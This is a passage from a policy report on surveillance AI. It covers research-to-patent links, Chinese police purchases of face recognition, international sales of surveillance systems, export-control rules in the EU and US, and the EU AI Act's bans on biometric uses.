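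| What the technology analyses | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Spaces people use, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unconnected with people | 1% | 1% |

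The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents, matching the totals in Nature Asia's summary of the published version.

These categories describe only what a system analyzes, so a phone lock belongs in the first row with a police watchlist, and an app that tells a blind woman what is on her kitchen table belongs in the third. Kalluri and colleagues use a broad definition of surveillance from surveillance studies, which covers any gathering of, or attention to, data that can be connected to other people. Under that definition the field is full of surveillance, but the definition does not help a regulator who wants to keep the app and stop the watchlist.

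The team also looked for technology that left people in full control of their data, and found none in the sample. The result is striking, but papers rarely mention where the data goes, which weakens it.

### What the keywords count

There were too many patents, 23,000, to read this closely, so the team searched them for 57 words and phrases and classified any patent that contained at least one as a surveillance patent. The 2023 list includes "surveillance", "prison", "army" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "street", "friend", "ad" and "disability". A patent for glasses that help people with a visual disability cross the street would count because it contains "disability" and "street".

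The team tested each word by reading ten randomly chosen patents that contained it, and dropped words that often meant something else. For example, they dropped "store" because it usually referred to computer memory. With a sample of only ten, a word that has the wrong meaning in one patent out of five would still produce ten good examples about 11% of the time, so some errors probably got through among the 57 words.

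In the 1990s, patents cited 664 of the conference's papers, and 50% of those papers had at least one citing patent that met the keyword test. In the 2010s, patents cited 2,327 papers, and the share was 79%. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents therefore rose from roughly 330 to 1,840, the fivefold rise that the published version also reports. Most of the rise came from a 3.5-fold increase in the number of papers cited by any patent, while the surveillance share grew by a factor of about 1.6.

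A paper counts if even one patent citing it qualifies, so papers cited by many patents are more likely to count. Only about half of the patents, some 11,000, met the test. Researchers who read patents by hand found human data in 86% of them, so the word search probably missed many patents that fit the broad definition and caught some harmless ones.

The pattern is nevertheless widespread. Among institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries and 69% of subfields. The United States produced more of these papers than the next several countries combined, with China second. Some of these subfields, such as computer graphics, have no obvious connection to surveillance.

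Patent data can make the links between civilian research and surveillance look stronger than they are. A patent shows what an applicant wanted the exclusive right to make, but not whether anybody built the system, sold it or used it on a crowd. Applicants have good reason to list every use they can think of, and a patent may cite a paper only as background. Other errors make the links look weaker than they are. The citation data includes about 78% of true links between papers and patents, and intelligence agencies do not usually patent what they build. Publication counts also leave out classified work and unpublished company research, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

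CSET's study of papers from 2015 to 2019 used a narrower definition, covering algorithms such as face recognition that could be used to surveil individuals or groups. It assumed that only a small part of computer vision may be relevant to any one concern. That view differs from Kalluri's 90% largely because the definitions differ.

The wording of papers would make any sorting harder. Kalluri and colleagues found authors who said that "objects" would include human body parts, and a paper on classifying objects whose text never mentioned people, although its first figure included the label "person sitting" in tiny print. They call this language obfuscating. Some of it may be ordinary shorthand, since "person" and "chair" are both labels on a detector's list. Either way, a reviewer who relied on a paper's stated purpose would miss much of what the method can do.

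### Protests and police purchases in China

Chinese government contracts record the stage after research, when police forces bought the products. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched almost three million of these contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 face recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang, in the north-east, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

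Beraja and colleagues matched these contracts, by place and quarter of the year, with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of protest between 2014 and 2020. The events came from GDELT, a database that extracts them automatically from news reports. Chinese censorship could distort the count, but they found very similar levels in reports from Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese state does not control.

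When a prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, or about 18 extra events in a quarter, its police signed about 0.7 more face-recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying face recognition, they hired fewer officers and assigned a larger share of the new ones to desk jobs.

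Places with more protest may differ in other ways, for example by being richer and able to buy more of everything. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared each prefecture with itself over time and allowed for changes in its income, population and tax revenue. They also used the weather, which police can't control, because a thunderstorm can change whether a crowd gathers in a particular city when people are protesting somewhere in China. They used a program to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, then looked only at the unrest those predictors accounted for.

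That calculation gave a stronger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations of extra contracts, compared with 0.20 in the simpler estimate. The figure depends on how the software randomly divides the data. Over 100 divisions the median was 0.24, so the effect is probably closer to the simpler estimate. The method also assumes that the weather affects police purchases only through unrest. Weather on its own did not predict purchases, which supports this assumption.

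### Did the purchases reduce protest?

Cities buy face recognition because they expect unrest, so a simple comparison would make the technology appear to cause protests. The researchers therefore looked at what happened when the weather favoured unrest. Such weather raised unrest everywhere, but by about a quarter less in prefectures whose police had already bought one standard deviation more face recognition.

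In the simplest version of the calculation, the reduction could plausibly lie anywhere from nothing to about a half. Police who had bought many cameras as well as face recognition saw a bigger reduction, of more than half, while cameras alone made no measurable difference. Although the weather was a matter of luck, police chose what to buy, and a force that buys a lot of face recognition may also be harsher in ways the data does not record. Beraja and colleagues checked past unrest, police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders, and none of these explained the result.

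They also looked at face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks. Those purchases had no clear effect on unrest, even though the suppliers came from the same list of companies. This is some of the best evidence that rules should take the buyer into account, but the estimates for both kinds of buyer are imprecise, and the difference between them could partly be due to chance.

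### How police work feeds commercial products

*AI-tocracy* suggests that police contracts do more than divert engineers from civilian work, so cutting off the surveillance business could cause significant losses elsewhere. Chinese companies must register new software with the industry ministry, so the researchers could count each firm's products before and after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest.

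Over the next two years, a firm with such a contract registered about ten more products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing faster before the contract. The split between commercial and government software is rough, because a neural network sorted the products by customer from their descriptions and was right only 72% of the time. One of the study's examples of surveillance software is a tool that helps parents find lost children, which also shows how hard the sorting is.

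Any government contract might help a firm through money or connections, so Beraja and colleagues compared these companies with others whose first contract, in a place with similar unrest, came from a hospital, school or other non-police body. The police contractors still registered about ten more products, five or six of them commercial. When the researchers adjusted for firm size and contract value, the gap shrank to four products, too small to distinguish from chance. They consider this adjustment too strict, because a large contract is one way police work helps a firm. Companies without contracts did not appear to lose commercial business as a result.

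Police contractors were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Exports were rare, with 176 deals among all 7,837 companies, so this result rests on a small number of firms.

Data is part of the explanation. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured how much surveillance video each police agency could collect. Firms that worked for agencies with a lot of video later wrote significantly more commercial software than firms that worked for agencies with little. A company can use the same footage to improve both a police system and a shop's customer counter. The economist Matilde Bombardini, discussing an earlier draft in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2021), credited this research with being the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important effects on commercial development.

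### Who buys abroad, and when

International AI sales are hard to count because customs statistics have no code for AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, built their own list of deals. They started with the sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, then searched company websites and news reports. Software picked out likely deals and people checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones, including 250 from China and 215 from the United States.

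Despite its title, the list includes sales to private companies, since many of these are subcontractors to governments. One entry is Bosch's security equipment for the bridge that links Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The main results hold when the researchers keep only "smart city" systems, the kind governments buy for urban monitoring.

The study compared mature democracies with weak democracies and autocracies among the 100 largest economies, classifying them by a standard score for political regimes. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country.

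| Supplier | 48 mature democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Democracies buy more than twice as many of these systems, but they are also richer and import more of most things. When the researchers adjust for wealth and distance and compare the deals with trade in other advanced goods, such as robots and drones, they find that weak democracies and autocracies are slightly more likely to import surveillance AI, by about three percentage points for any given pair of countries. The difference is much larger for China's sales, at about 22 points, though that estimate is uncertain and anything from 2 to 42 points would fit the data. American sales showed no such tilt.

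Three of the 23 American companies on the list (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on their sales, starting in 2018. These limits do not explain the difference between the two countries, because China's sales already leaned toward such regimes before 2018, though less strongly.

Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese deal in the same year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. That is a big increase, since the average country in this group signed only 2.2 Chinese deals in 14 years. The increase did not appear in the years before or after, in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not.

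The lowest of these estimates just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and yearly data cannot show whether the protests or the contract came first. A city-wide camera system can take many months to negotiate, so some deals may have been under way when the protests began.

The evidence on what happened after the purchases is weaker. Elections became less free and fair in weak democracies and autocracies that bought more systems from China during unrest. The researchers interpret the purchases and the decline as parts of one move toward political control, and do not claim that the software caused the decline. The decline was similar in size in countries that bought American systems during unrest, though that estimate is less precise. Of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought the most from China during unrest, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared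 with 5 of the 23 that bought the least. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

The list ends in 2021 and includes only publicly announced deals. Companies may not disclose their most controversial customers, although the results barely change when the researchers exclude American firms, which are the most likely to do this. The list would also miss a police force that downloads an open-weight face matcher and runs it on its own computers, because there would be no deal to record.

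### What a regulator could sort by

Reviewing research papers is a poor way to separate helpful uses from repressive ones. A panel that reviewed every computer-vision paper about human bodies or body parts would have to read 71% of the papers in Kalluri's sample, whereas the American pathogen panel reviewed only a handful of projects.

Civilian and surveillance work is easier to separate by company than by paper, but only partly. Only 14% of Chinese face-recognition firms won a security contract between 2013 and 2019, so a rule aimed at police suppliers would leave most firms alone. But those suppliers also make products for shops and offices, and penalizing them would affect those customers too.

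A government could weaken the link between civilian and surveillance recognition by forbidding companies to train commercial products on police footage. A company could still sell to both police and commercial customers, but it would lose one advantage of working for the police. The ban would also slow commercial progress somewhat. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021), in *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, conclude from an economic model that sharing government data may be justified when the benefits across uses are strong and citizens' worries about privacy are limited. The privacy condition is unlikely to hold in a country where police collect the footage to watch protesters.

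Officials can tell buyers apart more easily than models. An official deciding on a sale can find out whether the customer is a hospital or an interior ministry, and can learn from the news whether there have been protests in the capital. Still, a ban on sales to every weak democracy and autocracy in the study would stop only about a third of the deals. Some of the blocked deals would be for traffic control or ordinary policing, and the ban would not prevent misuse in the democracies that account for the other two thirds.

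In the average weak democracy or autocracy, China accounted for about a quarter of the deals, the United States for less than a tenth, and other countries for the remaining two thirds. Even a perfectly enforced American ban would therefore have left more than 90% of those deals unaffected.

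## Legal texts and licensing records: what export rules catch

A company usually does not need a government licence to sell a recognition system abroad, even to a police force in an authoritarian state. Officials in Brussels and Washington have tried to change this, but the rules they finished cover only named buyers and narrow kinds of covert surveillance. The most ambitious American proposal has not been adopted.

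### Five tests for one export

Most exporting countries take their control lists largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, including Russia but not China, that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Kolja Brockmann's 2026 paper for SIPRI explains how the tests behind these lists apply to AI. The table applies those tests to an open-weight face matcher of a few megabytes and to a finished crowd-scanning system, with cameras, matching software, a gallery and an alert screen, that a company sells to a foreign police force.

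| Test | Open-weight face matcher | Crowd-scanning system |
|---|---|---|
| Does a list entry describe it? | No | No |
| Did its maker specially design it for a listed item? | No | Only if the maker adapted it for, say, a military drone |
| Does a listed item require it as technology? | Very unlikely | Very unlikely outside military projects |
| Has its maker published it? | Yes, so it is exempt | No |
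| Does a catch-all apply? | Hardly ever, since nobody knows who downloads it | Mainly for military use in a country under an arms embargo |

An export control list describes each item by technical parameters, and anything that meets them needs a licence. Many thermal cameras are on the list, but those that take no more than nine frames a second are exempt, so manufacturers sell slow versions that can be exported freely. An inspector can measure a frame rate, but nobody has proposed a comparable number that separates a face matcher for phones from one for watchlists.

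Software can also need a licence if its maker "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a listed item. In 2023 the American military reportedly hired the software company RealNetworks to adapt its face recognition program for a small drone used in special operations. Bromley and Maletta think this rule could cover face recognition built for listed military equipment. The version that opens an office door would not need a licence.

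This test depends on the maker's purpose, and countries interpret it differently. The American definition excludes much of the software that companies develop for general use. A vendor that builds one matcher for phones, shops and police therefore has a better case for exporting without a licence than a vendor that builds only for police, even though both may supply police with equally capable software.

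"Technology", in export law, means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Brockmann thinks it could include training data and trained models. These need a licence only if a listed item requires them to reach the performance that put it on the list. Basic learning algorithms almost never qualify, because they have so many other applications. Training data is a better candidate, because the way people choose and label it can reveal its purpose. A million faces filmed from the height at which a military drone flies would reveal much more than a million studio portraits. Many arms producers also collect or commission their own data, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

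The exemption for software in the public domain covers the open-weight matcher regardless of the other tests. Even if all 42 states listed face matching, a model that anyone can download would generally still need no licence, so a developer can take a model out of the controls by releasing it publicly. Governments have good reason to exempt published work, as the Dutch dispute over the bird flu manuscript showed, and ending the exemption for face matchers would not recall the copies already abroad.

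Under the common international standard, catch-all controls apply to items meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, their delivery systems, or military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. A police force that uses a recognition system to scan a shopping street is not using it for military purposes, but a company that sold the same system to the army of an embargoed country could need a licence.

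### Why the shared list omits faces

The Wassenaar Arrangement is unlikely to add face recognition to its control lists. Its guidelines advise against listing materials and components in general commercial use, and face recognition is now in phones, cars and banking apps. All 42 participating states would also have to agree, and Russia has reportedly used its veto to block entries for some emerging technologies since it invaded Ukraine.

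Negotiators would also have to write the entry. An accuracy threshold would restrict the best phone locks. A limit on gallery size would better separate unlocking a phone from searching a crowd, but in many products that limit is only a setting, which a vendor could raise after delivery.

Wassenaar states have agreed to control exports of some equipment for tapping communications. Since 2013 their control list has covered systems that collect traffic from large internet networks, index its content and search it for particular people. In 2019 they added software that police use to search intercepted communications by name or number and then map a person's contacts or movements. Few ordinary businesses need either product, so the controls disrupt little legitimate trade.

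These entries give some control over mass transcription, although they do not mention it. A company that sells a complete system for searching a country's intercepted calls may need a licence for the interception and search software. The transcription model inside the system needs no licence if it is free to download, as Whisper is. An agency that already has the recordings can assemble the remaining parts itself.

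### Europe's rule on covert surveillance

The European Union has gone further than Wassenaar. Its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has a catch-all clause covering unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter needs a licence if its government informs it of such a risk. An exporter that discovers the risk through its own checks must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

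The EU's definition of a cyber-surveillance item leaves out most face recognition. It covers only items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The European Commission's 2016 draft of the law included "biometrics" in the definition, which would have made it possible to control face recognition. Companies and member states worried about the effect on European business, and the final text omits the word.

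Guidelines that the EU issued in October 2024 confirm the narrow reading. The item must be designed mainly for covert surveillance, and surveillance counts as covert only if the person being watched "cannot objectively expect to be under surveillance". The guidelines exclude surveillance cameras and similar tools. As Bromley and Maletta read them, the catch-all does not apply to a face recognition system that uses images from openly visible cameras. It might apply to one that analyses data extracted from information and telecommunication systems, such as pictures taken from people's accounts.

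So a company can export the crowd-scanning system in the example from Europe without a licence, but may need one for a product that searches for the same faces in hacked phones. This distinction makes sense for cameras without face-matching software, because people can see them, but less sense once software matches the faces, because a passer-by who notices a camera cannot tell whether it is searching for her or who will receive the result.

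Speech recognition fits the European rule better. Software designed specifically to transcribe tapped phone calls analyses data from a telecommunication system, and the speakers do not expect it. The rule would not cover Whisper, even without the exemption for published software, because covert surveillance is not Whisper's main purpose.

In September 2025 the EU's annual list update included, for the first time, items that the international groups had not adopted, such as quantum computers and certain semiconductor technologies. The update took effect in November, so the EU need not wait for Wassenaar. But all the member states had wanted these controls, and Wassenaar's rules had blocked them. Some of the resistance to biometric controls came from the member states themselves. A single country could still act alone, because the regulation lets each member state restrict unlisted dual-use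 items on human rights grounds.

When negotiators agreed the EU's AI Act, which prohibits some uses of biometric systems, Amnesty International criticised them for not banning exports of the same technologies and called this a double standard. Amnesty's 2020 report *Out of Control* gave examples of earlier European sales to China. The French company Morpho, now Idemia, won a contract in 2015 to supply face recognition equipment to Shanghai's police. The Swedish company Axis supplied cameras for Chinese public surveillance projects, and the Dutch company Noldus sold software designed to infer emotions from faces.

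The criticism is right about the gap in the law, but "banned at home" is imprecise, because the AI Act mostly bans particular uses. Police in Paris are barred from running some of the searches that a crowd-scanning product can perform, but a stadium or another police unit may lawfully use the same product for something else. An export rule that matched the domestic one would therefore have to control what a foreign buyer does after delivery. European officials could refuse a licence in advance to a buyer they distrust, but they cannot inspect a police control room in another country.

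### What America already lists

Since the 1970s the United States has required export licences for crime-control equipment that Wassenaar does not cover, on the grounds that it could be used for repression. The current list, in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of its regulations, includes "voice print identification and analysis equipment", polygraphs, fingerprint analysers and automated systems for searching fingerprint records. As of 12 August 2026 it did not include face recognition.

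An American company may need a licence to export a machine that identifies people by voice, but not one that identifies them by face. The voice entry does not cover transcription. It also fits current products awkwardly, because it names equipment, while a company can now sell speaker recognition as a program for an ordinary server. A related entry covers software specially designed for the listed equipment.

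The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, has had to separate helpful from repressive uses of fingerprints. BIS's *Fingerprint Analysis Equipment* explains that the export-control entry is meant for systems that can compare prints with possibly millions in a database. The entry does not cover verification equipment, such as door locks, thumb readers on laptops and attendance systems, which check a claimed identity or search a small set of known people.

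This distinction is close to the one between identification, as in a watchlist, and verification, as in a phone lock. It works for finished products, because a police booking station and a door lock are different machines. It works less well for parts. BIS recommends that exporters request an official ruling on a sensor that could go into a laptop, a lock or a police scanner. A face-matching network poses the same problem, and its maker can also send a copy abroad in seconds.

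When an item needs a crime-control licence, officials generally approve the export unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that the buyer will use the item to abuse human rights. The disorder condition fits evidence that weak democracies and autocracies buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Since October 2020, BIS has also considered human rights when reviewing licences for all other listed items. The rule is stricter for China because a law Congress passed after the Tiananmen Square killings suspends licences for crime-control equipment unless the president lifts the ban.

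### The 2024 proposal and what became of it

In July 2020 BIS asked the public whether it should add face recognition and other biometric surveillance systems to the list. Eleven of the 22 comments it received supported controls on end uses and end users instead of lists. Exporters argued that such technology is widespread and has many uses, so a list would cover too much, hold back American companies and soon be out of date. Some cited its use in airports and in cars that recognise their drivers. Other commenters described states that track people's movements and link them to biometric profiles.

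BIS (2024) responded in July with a proposal that combined both approaches. One part would have listed face recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, and related software. According to the National Law Review, exporters would have needed a licence for most countries. The proposal exempted software that only detects people or objects, and systems that let an authorised person into a phone, car, home or workplace. These exemptions settled the carmakers' objection but left airport face scans uncertain, because a gate that compares a traveller with her passport verifies her identity, while one that compares her with everyone booked on the flight searches a gallery.

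The other part would have required a licence to send anything on the American control list to a "foreign-security end user" in a country under an American arms embargo or a similar restriction. The term covered police and security agencies at every level, as well as prisons, labour camps, forensic laboratories and data centres that work for them. Fire brigades, ambulance services and search-and-rescue teams were exempt. BIS would have judged each application on the risk of human rights abuse, with a presumption of refusal where that risk was unacceptable. Americans would also have needed a licence to support agencies that BIS had named for this purpose, even without supplying an American product.

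BIS expected the whole rule to produce fewer than 200 licence applications. It estimated that companies spend 33,133 hours a year on licence applications and classification requests, at 29.4 minutes each, which works out to about 67,600 submissions. The rule would have added less than 0.3% to that total. An estimate that low is hard to reconcile with the fear that the controls would stifle an industry, and it suggests that BIS expected them to affect only a small part of the trade.

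The proposal would have covered the finished crowd-scanning system but not the open-weight matcher, because American export rules do not apply to published software. Jay Stanley gives the example of a camera told to report any Black man who enters a neighbourhood. This involves no face matching, so a vision-language model that did it could have been exported freely under the exemption for detecting people or objects. BIS cited software that infers ethnicity or religion as one of its reasons for acting, but the software entry covered "analysis and matching" for face recognition, and it is unclear whether that included a program that sorts faces by ethnicity without matching them.

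The entry was also unclear about voice. It would have covered software specially designed to analyse and match "voice, fingerprints, or facial features for facial recognition". Read literally, this would control voice matching only when it is used for facial recognition. BIS probably meant to control all three kinds of matching, but an exporter would have needed to ask BIS to confirm that.

BIS received 17 comments on the proposal before the comment period closed in October 2024, after a short extension. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reports that the proposal was at the final-rule stage in that autumn's list of planned regulations. The proposal is no longer among the highlights of the Trump administration's first such list in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule,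 New Tech Controls* (2025).

A summary of the same 2025 list by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does record the withdrawal of a rule to add and remove crime-control items. That was most likely a separate plan, "Crime Controls for Human Rights Concerns on the Commerce Control List", which had never reached the final-rule stage. Their summary of the July 2026 list includes no face recognition rule, whether pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn. BIS has therefore not adopted the proposal, and seems to have dropped it without saying so.

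The American government has let its proposed export rule on police customers lapse. A companion proposal from July 2024, on military and intelligence customers, is still on the July 2026 list and could appear within a year. Officials have moved another pending measure to the long-term list. It would require licences worldwide for certain systems that monitor telecommunications networks.

### Naming the buyer: the Entity List

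American officials have acted against recognition companies mainly through the Entity List, which names foreign companies, agencies and people. Anyone sending them goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, even if the item is not on a control list. By July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had added 103 names for human rights reasons.

The best-known entries date from October 2019, when BIS listed 28 Chinese organisations for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were the region's public security bureau and bodies under it. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the speech recognition company iFlytek, and three face recognition companies, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. CloudWalk, another face recognition company, followed in 2020. BIS reviews most applications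 to supply these organisations under a presumption of denial.

The list restricts what these companies can buy from the United States but not where they can sell their own products. Their annual reports show that most of the large ones kept growing.

| Company | Main business when listed | Revenue in 2019 (billion yuan) | Revenue in 2024 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Surveillance cameras | 57.7 | 92.5 |
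| Dahua | Surveillance cameras | 26.1 | 32.2 |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition | 10.1 | 23.3 |
| SenseTime | Face recognition and other vision software | 3.0 | 3.8 |

These totals cannot show what the companies would have earned without the listing. All four sell mostly in China, where government demand may have mattered more than American parts, and the figures include products unrelated to surveillance. Nearly two thirds of SenseTime's 2024 revenue came from generative AI, while revenue from its vision business had shrunk to little more than a third of the whole company's 2019 revenue. Tighter city budgets in China are at least as likely a cause of that decline as the Entity List.

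Listed companies also found ways around the restrictions. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2023 that iFlytek was renting time on advanced Nvidia chips it could not buy, and that SenseTime had used intermediaries to obtain restricted components. The list also does not keep these companies from using published models, which anyone may download.

A listed company can avoid the restrictions simply by buying through a subsidiary that BIS has not named. In 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls it one of the year's most consequential changes in export control. The government then postponed the rule for a year, until November 2026. In July 2026 officials expected to issue a final version within a year.

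The Entity List thus distinguishes between customers better than item lists do, but it has less effect on what they do. BIS can name the police of Xinjiang without restricting a hospital in Shanghai. However, a recognition company that already has its software, its engineers and a large home market can continue without American suppliers, and the Xinjiang police can buy from such companies. The listing would have more effect on a buyer that depended on imported systems.

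### China's own controls

China also restricts exports of some recognition technology, but mainly to keep it from foreign competitors. In August 2020 its commerce ministry added speech synthesis and voice interfaces, including speech recognition, to a list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. A rule with that aim gives officials little reason to block a sale over possible misuse by a foreign police force, although China is the supplier in about a quarter of the surveillance AI deals made by weak democracies and autocracies.

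### Servers and downloads

Export officers traditionally work at borders, where customs can inspect goods, but recognition software leaves a country as a file or does not leave at all. Brockmann notes that authorities see far less of such transfers than of shipped goods, and have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Many poorer states lack the staff for this. Some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

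Governments disagree about which act counts as the export of hosted software. According to WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025), which summarises an earlier paper by Brockmann and Lauriane Héau, German officials require a licence when a company uploads controlled software to a server outside the EU, while Dutch and British officials consider the user's location. The United States exempts some cloud software if end-to-end encryption prevents the hosting company from reading it, but not if the customer is on a restricted list or the server is in an embargoed country.

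Suppose a company keeps controlled surveillance software on a server in Frankfurt and gives a police force in Egypt a password. The company has not uploaded the software to a server outside the EU, so the German test for uploads would not apply. Under the Dutch or British approach, the location of the police would matter, so the company would probably need a licence. A vendor with offices in several countries therefore has a reason to run the service from the most lenient one.

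Hosting still gives a government a host it can instruct. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took two of them offline after a directive from BIS, and the Commerce Department reversed its decision weeks later, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). Such an order can be blunt, because taking a model offline removes it from every customer, whatever they use it for.

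Export rules are much harder to apply to software that anyone can download. A developer who posts a face matcher does not choose the recipients and may never learn who they are. A website could block visitors from particular countries, but they could still get the file through a server elsewhere or from somebody who has a copy. Catch-all controls depend on an exporter who knows, or whom officials can warn, that a particular buyer intends harm, and a public download has no particular buyer to check.

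### What SIPRI's researchers would change

Brockmann suggests that governments add specific entries for sensitive AI, such as face recognition, to the Wassenaar or EU control lists. Technical parameters in these entries would help exporters classify models and training data. Governments could also publish how they interpret "required" and "specially designed", and extend controls on military end uses to risky buyers and destinations that current rules don't cover.

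An EU entry is the more realistic of the two routes after the 2025 update, and it could be modeled on the American fingerprint rule. Legislators could control finished systems that identify people in a large gallery from live or recorded video, and exempt verification. The rule would cover vendors that deliver complete systems to foreign police, since these systems need installation, training and repairs and are hard to sell in secret. It would not stop a capable police force from assembling its own system from a free model and ordinary cameras, and, as industry warns, it would leave the market to vendors outside Europe. The loss of the market is a real drawback, but it is more a reason to act with other exporting countries than to leave every sale uncontrolled.

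Bromley and Maletta favour wider catch-all controls for unlisted items that may end up in military and security equipment. They also want governments to require any company or university that takes public funding for military research to run an internal programme for complying with export rules and to check its work for effects on human rights. American officials attach conditions to biology funding in the same way, and the weakness is the same, since a company that needs no grant can ignore them.

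The two researchers expect many exports to stay outside the controls, so they also rely on human rights due diligence, in which a company investigates the harm its products may do and acts on what it finds. United Nations and OECD guidelines recommend this for all companies, and the US State Department has published advice for sellers of surveillance products, including face recognition. Most of this is voluntary. Europe's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence requires very large companies to carry out these checks, but it exempts the distribution of export-controlled products once a government has authorised the export.

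That exemption complicates the case for adding crowd-scanning systems to the EU's control list. A large vendor with a licence would then no longer have to examine the sale under the directive. The licensing officer's judgement at the time of the application would replace a duty that could otherwise continue after delivery, when the police force may change who is on its watchlist.

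## Observation of deployed systems: what rules on use achieve

Once police have a working recognition system, export controls can do little more, so the remaining option is to limit how police use it. The European Union has written the most detailed limits, Britain has relied on its courts and on police policies, and some American cities have passed bans. Police have now worked under all three approaches long enough to show where each fails.

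### What Europe's AI Act forbids

The bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025. Four of them concern biometric data, meaning machine-readable measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as a face or voice embedding. The table summarises these four, based on the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Banned practice | What the ban covers | Main exception |
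|---|---|---|
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage | Supply for that purpose, and use | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Supply for that purpose, and use | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Supply for that purpose, and use | Categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
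| Identifying people live, at a distance, in public places for law enforcement | Use only | Three kinds of police search |

The ban on live identification covers only use, so it binds the officers who switch a system on, not the company that sold it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when four conditions are all met. The system must identify people at a distance without their active involvement, work in real time, operate in a place open to the public, and serve law enforcement. The ban therefore does not cover a phone that checks its owner's face, a supermarket that looks for known shoplifters for its own purposes, or police who search a recording the next day. However, police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short artificial delay.

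Police may still search live for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also search live to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each member state must first pass a law that allows such searches, and it may allow only some of them.

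If police in a country with such a law want to use station cameras to look for an abducted girl, they must assess how the search will affect people's rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must then agree that the search is necessary and covers no more time, places or people than it has to. In an emergency the police can start the search and apply for approval within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the results. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the police must notify two regulators.

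The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out lighter conditions for searches of recorded footage. Police looking for a particular suspect must ask a judge or an independent authority for permission within 48 hours. They need no permission for the "initial identification" of a possible suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence, and identifying an unknown person is the most common reason to run such a search. Article 26 forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, but it sets no minimum for how serious the crime must be.

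The European Parliament approved changes to the Act in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the four biometric bans. It added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

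The postponed duties include those in Article 26. Until these apply, police searches of recorded footage fall mainly under a 2016 directive on police data, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary and leaves the details to national law.

### Phone calls turned into text

None of these bans covers plain transcription of phone calls. A program that turns a tapped call into text does not compare the speaker's voice with any stored voice, so it does not identify anyone in the Act's sense. If an analyst then uses software to guess a caller's religion from the transcript, the ban on sorting people does not apply, because the words are not a measurement of the speaker's body or manner of speaking.

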